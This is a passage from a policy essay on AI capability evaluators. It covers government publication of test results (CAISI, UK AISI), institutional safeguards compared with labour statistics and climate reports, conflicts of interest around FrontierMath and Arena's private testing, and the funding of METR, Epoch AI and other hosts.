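These reports include American models for comparison with the Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks, two of which test hacking. One of those two is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on it, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Opus 4.8 38 per cent. CAISI ran these tests with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers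 can't do. A public record needs figures like these, and the government published them five weeks after the reported pause, in the appendix to a report about a Chinese model.

Six days later the British and American institutes disclosed less. The text of their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not name the American models it compares with Kimi K3. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI had already published a named result for the same simulation in the spring. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The anonymity may not have been Washington's idea, since UK AISI's own Trends Report names no models either.

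The other gap concerns Chinese models. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship. Khanna pointed out in his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) that Trump's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

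The documents support Khanna on the main point. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* included censorship among its headline findings. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, and has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. CAISI may have begun leaving out censorship before June, because all nine benchmarks it used for DeepSeek V4 in the spring tested ability.

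Khanna also accuses CAISI of refusing to publish its findings, but CAISI may have stopped running the tests and had no findings to publish. He counts Fall among the directors the White House ousted, which goes further than the reporting on Fall's resignation.

The missing censorship results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House lets CAISI publish whatever makes China look bad, because an administration with that aim would have kept them in. In a letter requesting a reply by 1 September, Khanna asked for the reasons for the reported pause, the deleted agreements and the changes of director. His only question about censorship was whether CAISI will test future Chinese models for it.

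### The case for secrecy

The order's published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives no reason for classifying the government's tests of models' hacking skills. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The best reason comes from a critic, Hickok (2026), who acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that enemies who could study the benchmark might work out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

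There are other good reasons for secrecy. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could train a model to score just below it. A ranking of unreleased models would help criminals decide which company's model to steal or whose safeguards to attack. UK AISI also withholds the details of its dangerous tests.

But the order covers less than the reported pause did. It covers hacking but not mathematics, software or science. It doesn't mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult, through the director of NIST. It also allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd thinks the text lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when sharing is appropriate, while Hickok thinks it lets the director decide which models are covered. The wording allows either reading,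 and under both an intelligence agency makes the most important judgement.

Hickok mainly objects that outsiders cannot check the results. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Security staff at power companies and banks, who have to defend against these models, may never learn how the models scored. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or tests cars, it publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data.

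NIST also published unflattering results about commercial products in its 2019 face recognition test, which Whittlestone and Clark took as their model. An American agency can therefore publish such results when its government lets it.

An institute can also publish scores while keeping the test tasks secret, as CAISI does with PortBench. An attacker who sees a model's score on a hidden hacking test learns roughly how good the model is, which they could learn by trying it, and almost nothing about which weaknesses the test contains. This argument works for models already on sale, but if a model is still inside a company, its score may be worth hiding until the developer has secured the model.

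### A closer link to the White House

The Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

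The second view is worth considering because distance from political leaders hasn't helped CAISI much. People close to the president, not CAISI's testers, decided in June what would happen to Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer, while UK AISI's letter went straight to the prime minister.

However, an adviser can become more influential by speaking only in private, and staff with a direct line to a leader may learn not to publish what that leader dislikes. The British link is also easier to see, since the government announced Jade Leung's two posts and the prime minister published the letter. If the former officials are right, the American link is informal, so outsiders have no record of what the White House asks for or gets. Critics already have little trust in the administration. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that its cuts to agencies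 and openness to outside interests make it harder to believe that it can oversee AI.

### Labour statistics and the climate report

Two other American cases from 2025 are better tests of legal protection, because the bodies involved had more of it than CAISI does.

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The law gives the commissioner a four-year term but allows earlier removal, so McEntarfer had no obvious legal case for keeping her job.

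The bureau still published its next report on schedule, on 5 September. The report was worse for the president, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June's small gain to a loss. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni to replace McEntarfer. Antoni, a think-tank economist, had suggested suspending the monthly report. He needed the Senate's approval, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

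Since 1990 the law has required the US government to produce a national climate assessment every four years, but this has not protected the work from cuts. The next assessment is due by 2027. Noor and Canon (2025), in *White House Ends Funding For Key US Climate Research Body*, reported that NASA had ended its contract with the consulting firm that coordinated the work. One federal employee told them there was "no coming back from this". Later that month the administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer scientists who were helping to write the assessment.

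The same law had worked better in earlier decades. In 2007 a federal judge ruled that George W. Bush's administration had broken it by failing to deliver an assessment due in 2004, and ordered one by the end of May 2008. The government met that deadline. In 2018 Trump's first administration published an assessment that predicted heavy economic damage from warming, even though Trump said he didn't believe it.

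### Which protections worked

| Body | Protection in law | What the government did | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four-year term; Senate approval of the head; release dates set in advance | Dismissed the commissioner | The next report came out on time |
| National climate assessment | Duty to report every four years | Ended the contract and dismissed the authors | The next report lost its organisers and writers |
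| CAISI | None specific to its publications | Removed a director after four days; reportedly paused reports | Reports on Chinese models continued |
| UK AISI | None specific to its publications | No known interference with a report | Named results continue, on no fixed schedule |

McEntarfer's fixed term did little to protect her from being fired. It would have protected her more if the law had let a president remove the commissioner only for misconduct, though presidents can challenge such limits in court. Senate approval was more useful because it gave people outside the White House a say over her replacement. Burns and Fall each took over CAISI without a Senate vote, so the Commerce Department could replace Burns with Fall within days.

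The most effective protection was the release calendar. American statistical agencies announce the dates of their main economic reports long in advance, and political officials aren't supposed to comment on the figures before they come out. The president's advisers see the jobs numbers the day before but can't change them. If a report didn't appear, people would notice that morning and financial markets would react. CAISI has no fixed publication dates, so if it shelves a report, there is no missed date to point to. Outsiders can't even list the more than 40 evaluations it had finished by May.

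A publication calendar can't be kept without money and staff. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting its household survey for October, so there is no US unemployment rate for that month. A calendar also works best for a survey that repeats the same questions every month, whereas new AI models arrive irregularly and the tests have to change with them.

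The climate case suggests that a duty to publish is only as strong as its funding and the patience of those who sue to enforce it. The judge's 2007 order produced a report that was three and a half years overdue. A late report was a reasonable remedy for climate science, where the main findings change slowly. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, so a capability record that late would miss about twenty models.

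A congressional committee could also call CAISI's acting director to testify every quarter and ask which models the institute has tested. Congress did something similar in 1971. The Nixon administration had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from holding its monthly press briefings after an official's account of the unemployment figures contradicted the labour secretary, so the Joint Economic Committee began calling the commissioner to testify about the figures each month. So far members of Congress have mostly sent letters about CAISI, and the administration can answer those slowly or not at all.

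The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's tasks into law, but the cases above suggest that this isn't enough. The climate assessment was also required by law. A stronger bill would set a deadline for publishing results and specify who approves them. For example, it could require CAISI to publish scores within 30 days of a tested model's release, let CAISI's own scientists decide what to include, and require CAISI to list anything it withheld on security grounds. METR already does something like this when it discloses that Anthropic has redacted its evidence.

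Developers would object that they hand over models voluntarily and might stop if they knew the results would be published. That is a serious problem for tests of unreleased models, where CAISI depends on their goodwill. It matters less for models on sale, because CAISI can buy access to them, so a duty to publish could cover those alone.

### What protects UK AISI

UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. No law fixes its director's term or the dates of its reports, so it had no legal duty to publish a second edition of the Trends Report. A minister could end its posts without asking Parliament.

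Britain's official statistics already offer a model for greater independence. The UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than ministers, has overseen them since 2008. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics also stopped letting ministers see its figures the day before publication. Parliament could give UK AISI a similar status, or apply the same release rules to its test results while leaving it inside the ministry. The second option would be quicker and would keep the contact with officials that makes the institute influential.

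In practice the institute has published a good deal of material that a nervous government might have blocked, including named results for American models and the account of its own agents' actions against outside organisations. It also sometimes says in advance what it will test. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as two other Chinese models once the weights were public. Like a release calendar on a small scale, such an announcement lets readers notice if the result never appears.

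No British government is known to have tried to suppress one of the institute's findings, so it isn't clear how much pressure this openness would withstand. The prime minister welcomed the most alarming document the institute has produced. A harder test would be a result that embarrassed the government, such as a finding that a model already used across the civil service was easy to hijack, or one that threatened a large investment by an American company.

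Ministers can also control the record less visibly by deciding what the institute studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. No one had to withdraw a report, and readers of the institute's later work would not notice the omission unless they knew what it used to cover. Neither a release calendar nor a fixed term would prevent this. A law could help by listing the subjects the institute must report on, as the American climate law does, and by requiring ministers to tell Parliament when they want to drop one.

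## Do ties to AI developers bias the results?

Developers, like ministers, have an interest in what a tracker reports, and most hosts have some tie to them. A developer that pays a host can stop paying, and one that sees a test in advance can prepare for it. Staff who have just left a developer, or hope to work for one, may judge it leniently. A host that owns shares in AI companies gains when AI in general looks impressive. Even a host with no financial tie to developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them if it wants early access to their models.

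Most of these ties are only grounds for suspicion. In two cases, a mathematics benchmark and a popular ranking, there is enough data to check whether a tie changed any scores.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems usually take a specialist several hours and sometimes days, and no model could solve more than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch added a footnote to its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

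The footnote didn't explain how far the support went. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained online that nobody had told the mathematicians about it, and Epoch published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. This meant OpenAI could study a test that was also used to score its rivals' models.

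Epoch said its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

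The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can run a test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. OpenAI said that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3.

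Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly without being asked. It also relied on the held-out set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this set a sham because OpenAI would still receive the questions and could find mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch could. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3.

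The prediction was wrong. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result within days, on 18 April, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI had not exactly lied, because its December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. But the higher figure got the attention, and it came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI sold. Epoch published its result even though OpenAI, its customer, was unlikely to welcome it.

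### Did OpenAI's access raise its scores?

Epoch later compared how an OpenAI model did on problems that OpenAI had seen and on those it hadn't. FrontierMath now has three ordinary tiers and a much harder fourth one. For Tier 4, Epoch keeps both the questions and the solutions of the held-out problems to itself, which answers Romer's objection. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

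| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In FrontierMath's lower tiers, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but in Tier 4 it did better on the ones OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern in Tier 4. Five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch had held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

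This is reassuring but isn't proof, because with only 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with OpenAI's access having added anywhere from nothing to 25 points to its score. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Running a rival's model on both sets would show whether they are, because no rival has seen either set.

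The question barely matters now for Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent, and the software company Vellum, which reproduced OpenAI's table, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 per cent. On the 41 private problems that remain in Tier 4, those scores equal 40 and 36 correct answers. Anthropic never had the solutions, so a model can clearly solve most of the tier without them. OpenAI's access could explain at most a lead of four problems.

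Ordinary mistakes probably distorted FrontierMath's scores more than OpenAI's access did. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The corrections raised every model's scores but left the rankings much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore understated the mathematical ability of every model, including those from OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark.

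### Private tests on Arena

Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between answers from two unnamed models, so no company can own the questions. But it has been accused of letting big developers choose which of their scores the public saw.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering about two million votes and 243 models from 42 companies, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers entered many versions of a model under code names, saw the scores privately, and published only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions in the ranking in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in spring 2025, or 43 counting Arena's separate image ranking. Google had ten and university laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

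The practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so its score is partly luck. If the typical error is s points, the best of N equally good versions will on average score too high by

c(N) × s

where c is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. A developer that enters only one version gets no such bonus.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The result depends on how much the versions differ, which they had to assume. Arena objects in *Our response* that the amount they assumed is arbitrary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote. An 11-point lead means that people prefer a model's answers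 about 52 per cent of the time, while a 100-point lead means 64 per cent.

The two sides seem to be measuring different things. With 3,000 votes, the typical error is around six points, so the best of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high. Arena's figure is close to that, which suggests it reflects only luck. New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the version voters like best from many that really differ. Arena sees such selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

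The version of a model that voters like best isn't always the best model or the one on sale. The version of Meta's Llama 4 that did well in Arena's ranking was neither. Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the public version to the ranking and changed its rules.

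Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live ranking. They entered the same small image model twice without telling Arena, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical pair overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to discard the lower score would still rank ahead of four more models because of that noise.

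Singh and colleagues proved that the rules allowed a biased ranking and explained how the bias would arise. They could count Meta's private versions but couldn't see their scores, so how much any company gained in practice remains unknown.

### The data that votes produce

A developer whose models appear often in Arena also collects more of the visitors' questions, which it can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models from many companies had together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 per cent of the votes, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3 per cent. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

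Singh and colleagues replaced 70 per cent of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions modelled on Arena's, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't involve human voters. Singh and colleagues answer that models' results on ArenaHard and Arena are 98.6 per cent correlated. But that correlation holds for models in general, and a model trained on Arena-style questions might not follow it.

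Part of the dispute over open models comes from definitions. Arena complained that the study gave open models only 8.8 per cent of the votes when the true share was 40.9 per cent. The published paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models, whose makers release materials such as training data as well as the weights, and counts open-weight models separately. The two groups together come to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

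The critics also had a stake in the ranking. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and had felt that Arena showed them too rarely. They disclosed this and explained that Cohere's private versions had been part of the experiment. Arena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But the main findings don't depend on trusting Cohere, because they come largely from public voting records.

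Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, records changes to its method, and has released the code behind its rankings. But developers may still test as many versions as Arena has room for, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three versions at a time, and for a ban on withdrawing scores. Willison thought Arena's first reply had missed the issue of unpublished scores, which would help the public judge how good each company is at building models.

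Money doesn't explain how the problem began. The study's data end in April 2025, when Arena was still close to its origins as a university project. Arena, then called LMArena, announced paid evaluations for businesses and AI developers on its blog that September. Singh and colleagues think the unequal treatment may have built up gradually, through small concessions to large developers that had many models to add. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as sources of Arena's money. Now that developers are paying customers, there is more reason to watch for such concessions.

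### Epoch's customers and investments

Epoch publishes much more about its income than Arena does. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list that may omit work worth less than $30,000, it names four frontier developers as partners or clients:

| Developer | Work by Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); an audit of FrontierMath's data, and a program for checking answers to unsolved problems (2026) |
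| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); a test of its mathematics assistant on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. It publishes the amounts of donations of $70,000 or more but not what developers pay for its work, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it. Epoch tries to charge developers at least as much as a commercial consultant would, and it uses the profit mainly to pay for its public research. The index therefore benefits a little whenever a developer hires Epoch.

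Epoch's protection against influence is editorial independence. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full control over anything it can publish. This is weaker than a flat rule because Epoch describes it as one of several considerations, along with whether it can learn from the partner and whether the price is good. It also doesn't cover private work, which Epoch says is an exception, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. The FrontierMath contract also shows that a host can be free to publish every score and still be unable to say who paid for the test.

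The newer benchmark of unsolved problems has better terms. A grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the work. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but in *FrontierMath*, its introduction to these problems, it promises to offer access to everyone on the same basis. OpenAI is a customer but can't keep its rivals out.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that its work will matter most if AI grows quickly, and that the shares would then give it more money to spend. This hedge is sensible for a research group but awkward for an organisation that keeps the public record. Epoch's capability index is unlikely to move share prices much. Its figures on chip sales and data centres are more likely to, because investors use that kind of information, and Epoch's clients include the hedge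 fund Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia. Readers can't judge the conflict for themselves because Epoch doesn't say which companies it holds or how much.

There is no evidence that these ties have changed the index. Anthropic set the index's record in November 2026, though it has bought less from Epoch than OpenAI or Google DeepMind have. Epoch published the low o3 score while it was working for OpenAI. Two examples can't rule out a small bias, but they make a large one unlikely.

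### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has stricter rules. It takes no funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or donations that such employees direct. In an older post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Many employees of developers own part of the company they work for, so the current, stricter rule removes a real conflict of interest.

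But METR uses the companies' free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and it would have to spend donations on tokens if the companies stopped giving them away. So a developer could still withhold tokens as well as access to its unreleased models. Epoch gets more money from developers but needs their permission less, because it can buy access to most of the models it scores.

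METR promises to disclose any remaining conflict of interest in its reports on companies. But its confidentiality rules cover funding and relationships with developers, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), so some of that information may be secret.

Donation rules don't address evaluators' careers, or the social ties to AI companies' employees that METR has admitted. Barnes also wrote that the rapidly rising pay at those companies made it harder to recruit, and the same pay might tempt evaluators to leave for a developer. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had assessed would help, but would also make recruiting harder. No data show that moves between evaluators and developers have changed a published score. Such an effect would be hard to detect because it would come through which tests people chose to run and how much effort they put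 into them.

### Payments between hosts

The hosts also pay each other, and these ties get much less attention.

| Who pays | Who receives | For what |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | METR | Funding for its work |
| European AI Office | METR | Advice on the risk of losing control of AI |
| European AI Office | Epoch AI | Technical advice (2026) |
| UK science and technology department | Epoch AI | Advice (2024–25) |
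| METR | Epoch AI | A software engineering benchmark (2025) |

A government has less reason than a developer to want a particular model to score well, but government funding could make hosts reluctant to criticise each other. If METR found a serious flaw in one of UK AISI's tests, it would have to criticise a funder publicly. Nobody has shown that funding has had this effect.

Shared work is a more concrete problem, because a flaw in the benchmark that Epoch built for METR could affect both groups' results. Each host discloses its own ties, but readers have to combine the lists themselves. The hosts could easily fix this by stating next to each score who paid for the test and who wrote it.

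### The comparison with credit ratings

Critics of paid evaluators sometimes point to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the borrowers instead, partly because investors could photocopy each other's rating books. Borrowers could then ask several agencies for an informal opinion and hire the most generous one, a practice known as ratings shopping.

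Moody's began charging borrowers a few years before S&P did, so the economists John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie could study the effect by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. In a 2012 paper they found that S&P was the stricter agency while investors were paying it. After it switched to charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that brought in higher fees. The most expensive failure came in 2006, when Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of securities based on American mortgages. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis.

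Arena's private testing closely resembles ratings shopping, since a developer can look at several scores and make public only the one it likes. Auditors under the Illinois law are also in a similar position to rating agencies, because the company under review chooses and pays them. The comparison fits Epoch less well, because Epoch publishes its index for free, is funded mostly by donations, and scores models whether or not their developers are customers.

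Errors in ratings of released models also come to light much faster than errors in mortgage ratings did. Few investors could examine the thousands of mortgages inside a security, and the loans took years to fail. Anyone can buy access to a released model. Epoch did so with o3, and the public learned within days that its result contradicted OpenAI's headline. American regulators also built the agencies' ratings into rules on what banks and funds could hold, so investors had to use them even if they doubted them. No law yet requires anyone to rely on a capability index, although one might if legislators used a score to decide which models need an audit.

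The comparison with rating agencies is much closer for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers want low scores on these tests, few outsiders can test a model with its safeguards removed, and a mistake might not be discovered until someone had used the model to cause harm. A paid evaluator's leniency could go unnoticed for as long as the rating agencies' did.

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that borrowers would still pay for ratings but couldn't pick the agency. The final law ordered a study first, and borrowers still choose their agencies. Kalkar and colleagues want the same separation between paying and choosing for AI evaluators. It would be easier to introduce now, while paid evaluation of AI is still a small business, than after evaluators and their customers come to depend on the current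 system.

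## Which hosts have funding that lasts?

Epoch AI and METR can stay somewhat independent of developers because donors provide most of their funding, so that independence lasts only as long as the donations do. Government institutes depend on budgets that ministers or legislators can cut. Public figures allow a rough comparison of five hosts.

| Host | Money | Who decides whether it continues | How long it should last |
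|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60m a year (about $80m), plus £120m promised in October 2026 | UK ministers | To March 2030 |
| CAISI | $10m a year, plus about $5m a year from a loan | Congress | One year at a time; the loan covers two |
| METR | About $71m in commitments over six months | Many donors | Several years, depending on how fast METR grows |
| Epoch AI | $22.7m grant in October 2026 | Mainly one donor | Nearly three years at the recent rate |
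| Arena | $150m from investors; sales above $30m a year | Investors and customers | As long as customers keep buying |

Two published comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets differ. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer gives CAISI about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for CAISI includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The rest of the difference probably comes from which year's British budget each used. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, UK AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million, and its £66 million for the year before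 is about $89 million, or nearly six times $15 million.

UK AISI has the longest funding settlement of any government host. In October 2025 its parent department, the science ministry DSIT, planned £240 million for it over the four years to March 2030, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The yearly sum stays flat, so 2 per cent inflation would cut its value by about 6 per cent by the last year. The same plan gives the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for things like weight and time, more than twice as much, with a rise every year.

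DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from programmes that don't deliver. The plan also runs past the next general election, due by August 2029. But it has already survived a change of prime minister, and the new government has promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If ministers spread that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget would rise to £100 million a year.

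CAISI doesn't have lasting funding, because Congress sets its budget every year and the loan runs out. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would authorize up to $20 million for it, about a quarter of what UK AISI gets, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, the new commitments would last almost five years. METR will probably spend the money faster, since it also wants to investigate AI incidents and track whether AI is speeding up its own development. The commitments are also only promises, and donors may pay them in instalments.

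METR lists a varied set of donors, including the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and UK AISI. The list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether one donor dominates.

The international panels have less secure funding. The donors who paid for the UN panel's first report may not pay for the next, and a cut to UK AISI could also hurt the International AI Safety Report, which relies on AISI staff. Stanford's AI Index has lasted longest, partly because collecting other people's measurements is much cheaper than testing models.

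### Epoch's dependence on one donor

Epoch AI publishes the date and size of most of its larger donations, so anyone can work out how much it depends on each donor. The listed amounts since June 2022 add up to $50.1 million, of which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96 per cent. Its October 2026 grant alone makes up 45 per cent of the total. The next largest source, at about 2.5 per cent, is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances.

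Coefficient Giving provides less than 96 per cent of Epoch's total income, because that figure leaves out small donations, paid work and a grant of undisclosed size from Schmidt Sciences.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has received most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their priorities change, and in 2024 their foundation stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on wild animal welfare and on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern.

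If Coefficient Giving lost interest in measuring AI, its October grant of $22.7 million would last Epoch nearly three years. That assumes Epoch spent about $7.9 million a year, the rate at which Coefficient Giving funded it over the previous 18 months ($11.8 million in total). After that, Epoch would have to find new donors, shrink, or sell more work to the developers it scores. All the other listed donors together have given $2.2 million since March 2023, roughly $600,000 a year, which might pay for two or three researchers. An endowment would need about $165 million to pay out $7.9 million a year at the spending rate Wallsten proposed for a research institute.

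A single committed donor still has advantages over a legislature. Coefficient Giving has supported Epoch every year since 2022, and its latest grant is by far the largest. Most of the money is general support, which Epoch can spend on whatever it thinks important. The arrangement has worked well so far, but Epoch has no backup if Coefficient Giving stops funding it.

Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, one of the publications that have followed CAISI's troubles most closely, so a single decision by the funder could weaken both Epoch and the journalists who report on trackers. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors, so Epoch and METR are less likely to run short of money at the same time.

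Donors can also fail. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had accepted $1.25 million from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the nonprofit promised to return the money.

### What it costs to stay current

Running models on short tests used to be cheap. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, less than $2 a run. By July 2026 Epoch was receiving a separate $600,000 grant just for computing. Its data centre tracker, which doesn't test models, got $2.74 million in March.

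Nobody publishes a full budget for a capability tracker, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a host employs 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and tests 20 models a year with 1,000 runs each, as many as METR uses for a time horizon. It also replaces 100 tasks a year and pays three people $100 an hour to do each new task, to measure how long it takes a human. The total cost depends heavily on how long the tasks are.

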